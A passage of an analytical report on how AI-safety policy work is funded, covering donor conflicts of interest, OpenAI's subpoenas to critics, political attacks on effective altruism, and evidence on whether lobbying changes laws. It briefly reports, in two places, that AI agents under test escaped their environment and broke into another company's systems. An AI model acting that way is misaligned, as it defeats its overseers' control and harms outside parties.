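SFF's support for these groups fell by almost half in two years, even though its main round for 2026 was nearly twice as large as the one before. Green-Lowe had noted in 2025 that SFF planned to limit its funding of 501(c)(4)s. The list doesn't show whether the three lobbying groups that received money in 2025 applied again or found other donors.

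Much more money now reaches political work by other routes. By the end of June 2026, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, four times Williams's best guess for a year of direct advocacy. But the group also spends money on advertisements and elections, and $20 million of the total came from Anthropic, which gave another $20 million in July. This makes it a poor replacement for an independent group that asks Congress to regulate every developer.

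The competition has also grown. Transformer describes a new 501(c)(4), Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's approach to AI regulation and does not disclose its donors.

Funders have begun to hire people who know politics. Open Philanthropy recruited a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after it rejected CAIP, and Caleb Watney has since joined. Longview Philanthropy's *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* advertises a job investigating grants and recommending them to donors. Green-Lowe complained that a policy researcher with no lobbying experience could fill the post.

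When CAIP closed, Williams knew of no other advocacy group that was drafting federal laws as ambitious as its model bill. He compiled a package of CAIP's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a "CAIP 2.0". The AI Policy Network and ControlAI now do parts of CAIP's work, and the Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026 goes much further than CAIP's model bill. CAIP survived as a legal entity without paid staff, and Green-Lowe offered in 2025 to return full-time if enough funding became available.

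Finding someone to lead a full successor could be as hard as paying for it. A person who knows the field told Williams that the leader would need a record of changing policy in Washington or influencing public opinion, and ideally management experience. The leader would also have to understand catastrophic risks, though a few months of study might be enough. Most of the field's advocates have at least ten years' experience, and there are few junior jobs where newcomers could start building a record that funders would trust.

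## Independence from donors and attacks on the funding

Some people who read about CAIP's closure suspected that funders were protecting their shares in AI companies. Others who doubt a think tank's independence may think that a donor tells the group what to conclude, or that one rich person's opinions shape a whole field without anyone giving orders. A rule that stops donors from profiting would not solve either of the last two problems.

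### Donors who own part of an AI company

A donor who owns shares in an AI company gains if the policies her grantees promote raise the share price. It isn't always obvious which policies would. Compulsory audits, for example, might hurt Anthropic less than its smaller rivals, while a ban on training larger models would hurt it badly.

Dustin Moskovitz is the most important case because so much of the field's money is his. He and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to Forbes reporting cited in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later estimated it at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company, a share that would be worth $12 billion at Anthropic's offering price. Good Ventures reported total assets of $10.1 billion in its latest tax filing.

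Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him "no personal benefit", which answers the charge of greed. But the foundation will have more to give to the causes he cares about if Anthropic prospers, so a law that damaged the company would leave it with less.

Coefficient Giving has a stricter policy for its own investments. Manifund reports that on 22 October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a stake in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient Giving has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. It expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

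This doesn't remove the link completely, because Coefficient Giving also gives the malaria charity cash. In August 2026 it announced a $212 million grant funded by Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If the donated shares rose in value by $50 million and Good Ventures then gave $50 million less in cash, Good Ventures would still capture the gain. It could avoid this by ignoring the value of the shares when it decides on cash grants. The policy also covers only investments that Coefficient Giving makes, so it doesn't affect Moskovitz's Anthropic stake.

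The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Outsiders can check whether it follows this rule more easily than they could check a promise about its motives. The rule also means giving up a lot of potential funding, since Anthropic's founders and staff are likely to be the field's largest new donors. It seems to allow donations from outside investors in these companies, such as Jaan Tallinn.

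The OpenAI Foundation can't avoid the conflict so easily because its wealth is mainly OpenAI shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that it held about $130 billion in equity. If a new law lowered OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion, ten times the total of the resilience grants it was finalising in June 2026. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience programme. The conflict hardly matters for a grant to develop vaccines, but a think tank that used the foundation's money to study whether OpenAI needs a licence would struggle to persuade anyone.

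The foundation could reduce the conflict of interest by selling shares or by letting outsiders choose the grants. In 2025 the San Francisco Foundation, a local grantmaker, asked California's attorney general to put the nonprofit's assets under independent governance (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*).

Recipients can set limits too. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, though they give it extensive free access to their models. In 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares indirectly fund METR, and that METR reviews Anthropic favorably in return. His post drew nearly five million views, and Protos reported the allegation without checking it. METR says it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. That denial covers direct payment, but assessing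 the alleged indirect funding would require knowing who METR's donors are and what they own.

### Donors who steer the conclusions

Donors rarely need to edit a report to influence it, because a director whose grant ends in six months may cut criticism before anyone objects, or choose a safer subject from the start.

The best-known American case involves New America, a Washington think tank that had received more than $21 million from Google, its executive chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran New America's research on monopolies, praised a large European fine on Google. *The New York Times* reported that Schmidt expressed displeasure and that New America's president soon told Lynn's team to leave. Google and New America both denied that Google had caused the departure, and the president blamed Lynn's behaviour towards colleagues.

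Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, looked for donor influence across thousands of organisations by matching grants from companies' foundations with public comments on proposed US federal regulations. Shortly after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same regulations as the company. Its comments were also more similar in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When recipients commented, the government's explanation of the final rule resembled the company's comments more closely.

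The timing suggests the money mattered, but a company may also fund groups that are about to take its side anyway. In either case, officials who thought the two opinions were independent were partly wrong.

In *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?*, a study of nuclear policy, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) looked at who funds prominent foreign-policy think tanks and interviewed people in the field. Funding from governments and companies with a stake in nuclear weapons was common, and interviewees described self-censorship. Interviews can show that self-censorship happens, but not how often.

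We can't learn much from either study about a foundation that has no product to sell, and nobody seems to have run a similar test on AI policy groups. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publish enough of their grants for such a test. A researcher could compare an institute's recommendations before and after it won a new funder with those of institutes whose funding stayed the same.

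No case like Lynn's seems to have become public in AI safety. The closest is the grant recommendation that SFF withdrew in October 2026, but SFF objected to the recipient's public statements, not to a research finding. Still, other grantees learned that they could lose an already announced grant because of a statement.

General support gives a donor less control than a project grant, because the donor doesn't approve each piece of work. Long grants also help because a director has to please donors less often. Some groups also write editorial independence into their rules. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters who cover AI, got most of its 2025 funding from Coefficient Giving but says that no donor controls its reporting. Such a promise is more convincing when the group could survive without that donor's money.

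### One donor's taste across a whole field

A funder can shift the balance of opinion in a field by choosing which groups to support, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 people want to start AI policy groups, and half favour safety audits while half favour a ban. A funder who finds audits more sensible supports 15 of the audit advocates and five of the ban advocates. Two years later it renews grants to 12 of the audit groups and three of the ban groups. Four-fifths of the surviving groups now favour audits, although the would-be founders were evenly divided. An official who met these 15 groups could easily mistake the funder's preference for a consensus among experts.

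The field's largest funder held lobbying groups to an especially high standard, which may partly explain why, by Green-Lowe's count, researchers far outnumber advocates. The legal limits on charities and the shortage of experienced lobbyists also explain some of the imbalance.

Rules about conflicts of interest can't fix this, because the funder may be sincere. The field needs donors with different opinions. SFF's method helps, since one enthusiastic evaluator can fund a group that the others dislike. Pooling many donors' gifts, as Astralis does, helps too. New donors will add less variety if they all hire advisers from the same small group of experienced grantmakers.

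### The fellows in Congress

The funding first became a political issue in October 2023, when *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Nobody disputed the payments, and Open Philanthropy's large grants to Horizon are on the public record.

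The article also suggested that the fellows were drawing Congress's attention towards distant dangers and away from rules that would immediately cost AI companies money. It pointed to ties between Open Philanthropy and the companies, such as the $30 million Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. Horizon answered that it does not pursue particular policies and that its fellows hold a range of views.

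The reporting showed that a donor had paid for access, which voters have good reason to want to know, but not that any fellow had changed a bill to suit the donor. The theory that this work protects AI companies has become harder to defend, because groups with some of the same funders now back laws that an industry super PAC network spends millions to stop. The theory is more plausible for Anthropic, which supports some of those laws.

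### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 OpenAI began sending subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. OpenAI used them in its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to block the restructuring. By October at least seven groups said they had received one, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation.

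*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) describes how Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received two subpoenas from OpenAI, one for Encode and one for himself. A sheriff's deputy brought them to his home during dinner. Tyler Johnston, the only employee of a watchdog called the Midas Project, also received two.

OpenAI demanded information about much more than Musk. According to Field, it asked the Midas Project to name every funder, with dates and amounts, and to hand over all its documents about OpenAI's governance. It asked Encode for communications about SB 53, the California safety law that Encode had helped write. Another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had to respond to questions about two other California bills.

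OpenAI suspected, sometimes on thin evidence, that Musk or another competitor was behind its critics. For example, one critic, the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, lives in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Encode and the Midas Project both say Musk has never funded them.

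Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a normal part of the lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief against the restructuring, and he wanted to know whether Encode had ties to competitors (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. But Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

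OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary wanted to know whether the groups' backers hold shares in OpenAI's competitors, which is a better argument than the one about Musk. Some do, including Tallinn, who provides most of the money SFF has given to Encode. But SFF lists its grants to Encode on a public web page, so OpenAI could have made this point without a subpoena and had no obvious need for Encode's messages to legislators.

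The court had doubts about the breadth of OpenAI's requests. In August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked further requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any involvement by Meta (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). In May 2026 a jury decided that Musk had sued too late. It never considered his claims (Metz and Rocha, *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead*), so the verdict did not settle any question about who funds OpenAI's critics.

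### The campaign against effective altruism

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed. The Trump administration, which opposes a slowdown, responded by attacking effective altruism, a movement many of the field's donors have been associated with.

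The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), President Trump wrote that people who warn of disaster are working for others who do not have America's interests at heart, but he named nobody and gave no evidence.

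A memo attacking the movement also circulated in the White House that month. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House, so it isn't an official document, although some reports call it a White House memo. The memo accuses the movement of preferring "foreigners over citizens" and "shrimp over families". It also mentions abortion and veganism, without directly connecting them to Amodei, its main target.

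David Sacks, a venture capitalist who shaped the Trump administration's AI policy, calls the groups tied to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Sacks had left his formal leadership role on AI by April 2026 (Smith, *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, 2026), but he still advises Trump. The Stanford Review, a student publication, makes the most detailed version of the charge, alleging that the movement planned the alarm of summer 2026.

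| Charge | What is documented | What is insinuated | Reply or contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei helped build the movement (the memo) | Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist, once shared a home with him and is married to his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president | Anthropic's warnings serve the movement | Amodei says he is not a member; Daniela Amodei says she does not identify with the term |
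| A "Doomer Industrial Complex" wants regulation (Sacks) | Many groups that want stricter rules share a few funders | They worry because someone pays them to | Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says his centre does not direct the movement |
| The movement staged a crisis (The Stanford Review) | Encode gave organisational help to an open letter signed by 1,300 AI company employees; a newspaper interview with a researcher leaving Anthropic appeared 18 minutes before he announced his departure online | Donors planned the alarm in advance | OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in that started it |

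The personal ties in the table are real, and The Standard's *Effective Altruism* gives more. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader and effective altruist now in prison for fraud, was an early investor in Anthropic. But a marriage or an old investment can't show who made which decisions in 2026.

The Stanford Review relies heavily on links of this kind, including old accounts on a discussion forum, former employers and former girlfriends. The timing of the newspaper interview is better evidence, because it shows that someone prepared a media launch. But most campaigns do that, and it doesn't make their warnings false.

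The article also gets some of the funding wrong. It says Tallinn leads both SFF and the Future of Life Institute, but the institute's president is Max Tegmark, and evaluators recommend SFF's grants. It also describes Public First as funded primarily by Anthropic, but Anthropic's $40 million is less than 40 per cent of what the network is known to have raised.

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay inspired effective altruism, at first thought the Defense Department's slogan was satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he writes that officials have misunderstood a movement that tries to save lives and prevent catastrophes. Robinson adds that the movement has for many years given much more money to global health than to AI. That is a fair reply to the claim that the movement exists to promote fear of AI, but it doesn't answer questions about how the AI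 money is spent.

### What the critics get right

The critics' best argument, which doesn't depend on a conspiracy, is that a few donors fund researchers, advocates and journalists alike. A senator might read a study about dangerous AI models, meet a lobbyist who cites it and then see a newspaper article on the same danger. If one donor helped pay for all three, she has heard fewer independent opinions than she thinks, like the regulators in *Hall of Mirrors*. Critics on the left also object to the concentration of influence. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* describes a coalition with substantial financial, media and lobbying power. It argues that the coalition's philosophy excuses great wealth, though it grants that some effective altruists fund worthy projects.

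The strongest answer to attacks on the funding starts with disclosure. Critics could map the network largely because funders publish their grants and recipients name their donors. But some money remains undisclosed, including most of the gifts to Public First, and this weakens the defence where the money is most political.

Industry also funds opponents of the safety groups, so a senator who hears from these groups will usually hear from companies too. The safety groups also disagree with each other in public. PauseAI, which SFF funds, wants to halt AI development, while LawAI prefers modest rules. Green-Lowe and Scott Alexander have openly criticised the largest funder.

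This disagreement is good evidence that donors don't dictate conclusions. It is weaker evidence against the worry that one donor's taste shapes the field, because nearly all the groups agree that AI could cause a catastrophe and differ mainly over what to do. A group that thought the danger was imaginary would not expect a grant. The absence of such groups doesn't show that the others are wrong, but a senator who wants to test the shared assumption should also consult people outside the network and look at incidents that the companies report.

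The attacks don't seem to have reduced public concern. In a *Politico* poll cited by Forlini, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. We can't tell from the poll whether the attacks had any effect, because people were also reading about AI agents breaking into companies.

### Tax investigations of nonprofits

No AI group is publicly known to be a target of the current federal investigations of nonprofits. People in the field are still worried, because the government has not said whom it is investigating.

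The attacks on the funding began with NSPM-7, a memorandum the White House issued after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in 2025. Its stated purpose is to combat political violence. According to FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, it lists "anti-capitalism" and extremism on migration, race and gender among the signs of such violence. In 2026 *The New York Times* reported on an internal memo about IRS investigators working for a task force formed under NSPM-7. The memo mentions at least four criminal investigations and says the task force has referred tax-exempt groups for audit.

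FIRE accepts that some of the cases may involve real crimes, but it objects that a directive which treats opinions as grounds for suspicion makes it hard to trust the reasons for any investigation. The warning signs FIRE quotes don't include concern about AI. But people who want to discredit effective altruism already publicise some members' support for open borders and views on gender, which are much closer to the subjects listed.

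An IRS audit could harm a charity even if it found nothing wrong. Staff would have to collect years of records, and the charity would have to pay lawyers. Donors might wait for the result, because gifts to a charity that lost its exemption would no longer be deductible. A group with only a few months of funds could close before the IRS cleared it.

### The cost for a new organisation

A subpoena is expensive for a new group even when the group is legally in the right. Encode had three employees in 2025, and free legal help saved it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. A $30,000 legal bill would use up about three weeks of funding for the three-person think tank in the earlier example.

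The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 in the year before OpenAI's demands. Lawyers told Johnston that he didn't have to produce everything, but when he then sought legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. In an interview quoted in Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston said the company had asked about every former employee and congressional office his group had spoken to. A founder who promises confidentiality to a source inside an AI company should therefore ask a lawyer early what to write down and how long she must keep it.

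Funders face some of the same risk. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. A donor who works at an AI company, or whose business needs the government's goodwill, may decide that a grant to a combative group isn't worth the attention it would draw. Nobody has measured how many gifts this concern has prevented, and donors who stay away seldom explain why.

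Many small gifts would make a group harder to intimidate and harder to portray as one billionaire's project, but they would rarely cover its whole budget. Donors to Longview's public fund gave about $690 each in 2025. At that average, the three-person think tank would need about 775 donors to cover a single year. But 100 people giving $300 each would cover the $30,000 legal bill, and losing any one of them would not stop the work.

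Before its first large gift arrives, a new group can also decide what it will disclose about its donors. It might publish the name of everyone who gives more than $5,000 and tell donors so in advance. Some would refuse to give on those terms, which would hurt a group with only four months of savings. But if a group keeps its donors secret, a reporter or a company's lawyer may name them.

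## Evidence that this work changes policy

Both the donors who fund policy work on catastrophic risk and their critics are more confident than the evidence justifies that the money changes what governments do. Most lobbying campaigns in Washington change nothing, and when one succeeds, it is hard to say which organisation made the difference.

### Why effects are hard to measure

Suppose a think tank publishes a plan for reporting AI accidents, and three years later a state passes a law that resembles it. In the meantime, other groups lobbied for the same idea, an AI company endorsed it, an accident made the news, and a sympathetic legislator became chair of a committee. The law might have passed without the think tank, and there is no way to find out.

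Legislative staff often know where a clause came from, but they rarely say so in public. The Center for AI Policy also would not name the three offices that accepted its edits to draft bills.

Counting victories provides little evidence that this work changes policy, because there are so few. Suppose a group's work raises a bill's chance of passing from 5 to 10 per cent, which would be an excellent result. To detect that effect by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 430 bills that the group had worked on and 430 similar bills that it hadn't. By comparison, the Center for AI Policy endorsed about a dozen bills in two years.

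### What studies of lobbying have found

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington and checked what had happened to each after two and four years.

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

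Ten issues that saw no policy change in the first two years saw significant change in the next two, so a funder who quits after two years may leave just before a success. When change came, it was usually large, which is why people keep lobbying despite such poor odds.

The side with more money and better-connected lobbyists did not win much more often, and resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. A group that stopped spending might still lose influence, because on most issues the two sides had similar resources, and Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that their spending cancels out. Existing law also tends to reflect what wealthy groups won in earlier fights, so they often only need to prevent change.

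The president's position mattered far more. When the administration defended the existing policy, the estimated chance of change within two years was 6 per cent, and 24 per cent when it did not. This may be partly because presidents prefer to defend policies that are already unlikely to change. But a group that asks Congress for strict AI rules while the White House opposes them would probably face odds closer to 6 per cent.

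Safety groups benefit from the bias towards existing policy when they oppose a change. In 2025 they opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate removed it. Attempts to block a change are more likely to succeed than attempts to make one, so funders should give groups less credit for skill when they win this way.

The study compared whole sides of each issue, so it can't show what one more organisation adds. It also covered only issues that already had lobbyists, whereas a think tank may do its most useful work earlier, by persuading officials that a problem exists.

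Political donations seem to buy better meetings. Kalla and Broockman describe an experiment on this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed 191 congressional offices asking them to meet some of its members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns, about a bill to ban a chemical. A randomly chosen third of the emails called the members "local campaign donors", and the rest called them "local constituents".

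| Who agreed to meet them | Described as donors | Described as constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone in the office | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. The top row represents about eight meetings for donors and three for constituents. The gap is probably not due to chance, but its true size is very uncertain. The experiment also provides almost no evidence about votes, because only nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in both groups.

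The pattern may not hold for other kinds of access. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran an experiment using public records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors did better. The two results could both be right, because answering a records request is a routine duty, whereas a meeting with a member of Congress is a favour.

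Evidence on think tanks is harder to find. *Hall of Mirrors* suggests that nonprofits' comments influence how officials explain their rules, but officials may also quote arguments that support a decision they have already made.

### Judging the advocates

The political scientist Steven Teles and the former foundation official Mark Schmitt think funders should stop trying to measure single campaigns. In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions. Both spent heavily, built broad coalitions and worked for a decade or more. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck.

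They recommend spreading money across many groups and strategies and judging all the grants together over the longest practical period. Even then, a funder needs patience, because if each of 20 grants has an independent 5 per cent chance of changing a law, there is a 36 per cent chance that none will.

Teles and Schmitt would also judge the advocates instead of their campaigns. A good organisation notices when the politics has changed, drops tactics that have stopped working and has the trust of others in its field. A grantmaker can find this out by reading the organisation's work and talking to people who deal with it, although Teles and Schmitt warn that rivals will be too harsh and friends too generous. This warning applies strongly to AI policy, where the same few people often fund, advise and sit on the boards of one another's organisations.

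This is sensible advice for choosing grants, but it makes a funder's mistakes hard to discover. A grantmaker who trusts her judgment of people can always explain a failed campaign as bad luck. She could guard against this by writing down a few predictions with each grant, such as whether a committee will hold a hearing on the bill within a year, and checking them later.

### The study behind the Nunn–Lugar programme

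In the autumn of 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin wanted to use part of the US defence budget to help secure the weapons and provide humanitarian aid. The White House gave them little support, and many members of Congress objected to helping an old enemy. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan on 13 November.

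Six days later David Hamburg, the president of Carnegie Corporation of New York, brought Nunn and a Republican senator, Richard Lugar, together with Ashton Carter of Harvard. Carter had just finished *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a Carnegie-funded study of how control of the arsenal could break down. He briefed the senators and stayed to help their aides draft a bill. On 21 November he repeated the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. Within days the Senate approved the new plan by 86 votes to 8, and President Bush signed it on 12 December.

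Carnegie Corporation's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) claims that the study "led to the development" of the law. The MacArthur Foundation also attributes the law partly to research and meetings that it and other foundations supported.

*Nunn-Lugar Report*, by the historian Soskis (2013), examines the case for Open Philanthropy. The failed plan is useful evidence because it shows how the same Congress treated a similar proposal shortly before Carter's briefing. But other things changed besides the briefing. Lugar gave the new plan Republican support, and its backers focused on weapons, which were easier to defend than general aid. Soviet officials and experts had also come to Washington to ask for help, and according to one account, they were mostly responsible for the sense of crisis.

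Nunn had worried about the weapons for months, and his staff were already working on a similar plan. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have got a bill through without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. Much of the evidence comes from people who took part, and their memories differ even on simple facts, such as whose office they met in and the date of the vote.

The foundations therefore probably got a better-designed bill, some months sooner. Those months could have mattered a great deal, since the Soviet Union ceased to exist two weeks after Bush signed. By 2009 the programme had helped to deactivate 7,514 warheads, but Carter's study can't be credited with all of them. If Congress would otherwise have acted the following summer, the study sped up the programme by about half a year. Russia might also have dismantled some of the weapons at its own expense. The Cato Institute, a libertarian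 think tank, attacked the programme as wasteful and dangerous.

The cost is as uncertain as the benefit. A single study costs little, but Carnegie had funded work on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, and MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million for related research in 1989. Carter and the senators already knew one another from meetings Carnegie had paid for. Without those earlier grants, Hamburg might not have been able to bring them together in six days.

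### California's veto and the law that followed

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, including through outside audits, in February 2024. Its official sponsors included the CAIS Action Fund and Encode. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because of objections from the technology industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

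SB 1047 failed, but it influenced later legislation. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed this approach by requiring companies to disclose their safety practices instead of telling them which technical measures to use. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. Newsom signed it that month.

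California's frontier AI law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the law's main requirements. The large companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

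Lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The law does not include audits, although Broadband Breakfast reports that Wiener expects them to return under a later governor.

Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, but their sponsorship doesn't show which provisions would be missing without them. Wiener had already written one bill on the subject, the governor's experts supplied the general approach, and a leading AI company wanted the law. The two groups probably made a bill somewhat more likely to pass in 2025 instead of a year or two later, and they may have saved some provisions that companies disliked. OpenAI demanded Encode's messages about SB 53, which suggests it considered Encode's role important but doesn't show what Encode achieved.

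Passing the law also does not necessarily reduce the risk. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but it did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents that summer (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Part of the reason is how the law defines a reportable incident. When a company loses control of a model, for example, the law requires a report if someone dies or is injured, and a break-in at another company may hurt nobody.

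SB 53's effect will depend partly on how officials apply it, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version required an annual independent audit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The agreed changes lowered the penalties, copied California's revenue threshold and created a state office to oversee developers, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Hochul signed the final text on 27 March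 2026.

New York's RAISE Act is still tougher than California's law in some respects. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. But the act no longer requires a yearly audit. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which does require independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The New York and Illinois laws both take effect at the start of 2027. New York has opened a website where large developers must register, and on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). These state laws could be short-lived if the federal government overrides them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome.

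The governor's announcement, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* (EIN Presswire), thanks legislators but names no advocacy group. This is weak evidence that the groups did little, since governors seldom thank lobbyists. But it leaves the role of Encode and the Secure AI Project much less clear than in California.

Their largest contribution may have been indirect. Hochul said that her law built on California's SB 53 and created a "unified benchmark" for the two states. SB 53 gave her a model that a large AI company had already accepted, which probably made it easier for her to sign a bill. It also gave her a reason to weaken New York's stronger bill to bring it closer to California's law. A group that helped pass SB 53 could therefore have made New York's law both more likely and weaker.

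### Estimating what a dollar buys

A funder can't wait for certainty, so she may try to estimate the value of a campaign in advance. Suppose a group wants $2 million to lobby for a federal law on DNA screening. The expected number of lives it saves per dollar is:

*p* × *r* × *H* / *C*

Here *p* is how much the group raises the chance that the law passes, *r* is how much the law would lower the chance of a catastrophic engineered epidemic over ten years, *H* is the number of deaths in such an epidemic, and *C* is the cost. Suppose the group adds 2 percentage points to the law's chances, the law lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, and the epidemic would kill 5 million people:

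0.02 × 0.0001 × 5,000,000 = 10 lives

At a cost of $2 million, that is $200,000 per life. All these inputs are invented. The table shows how the result changes when one input varies and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Cost per life, low to high input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of the law, *p* | 0.5 points | 2 points | 5 points | $800,000 to $80,000 |
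| Reduction in risk, *r* | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $2 million to $20,000 |
| Deaths, *H* | 1 million | 5 million | 20 million | $1 million to $50,000 |
| Cost, *C* | $1 million | $2 million | $4 million | $100,000 to $400,000 |

Saving a life costs $80 million if every input takes its least favourable value, and $1,000 if every input takes its most favourable value. Few people would defend either extreme, but changing *p* and *r* alone can move the cost from $8 million to $8,000.

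The reduction in risk is the most important input in this example and has the least evidence behind it. Studies of lobbying at least put some limits on *p*. If a typical bill has a 24 per cent chance of passing, one group among many is unlikely to account for more than a few percentage points of that chance.

Luca Righetti's GovAI study offers a rough starting point for *r*. His yearly estimates imply that, over ten years, the chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic is about 1.5 per cent without help from AI and about 10 per cent with it. The value of *r* would be near the bottom of the table's range if screening stopped one in a thousand of these attacks at the lower risk, and at the top if it stopped one in a hundred at the higher risk. Nobody has measured how many attackers a screening law would stop, because some would buy from foreign sellers or find another method.

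The assumed number of deaths can matter even more for laws meant to prevent human extinction. Replacing 5 million deaths with 8 billion makes the same campaign look 1,600 times as cost-effective, at $125 per life saved, even before counting future generations. Two donors who agree completely about the politics in Washington could still reach opposite conclusions about the campaign because they disagree about whether AI could kill everyone.

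The calculation is more useful for choosing between groups that want the same law. The reduction in risk and the number of deaths are the same for both, so the funder only has to compare *p* / *C*. A group that adds 2 points for $2 million is a better choice than one that adds 3 points for $4 million, whatever the law is worth. The funder still has to guess *p*, but a grantmaker who knows the advocates and the legislators can try to estimate it.

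### When the work does harm

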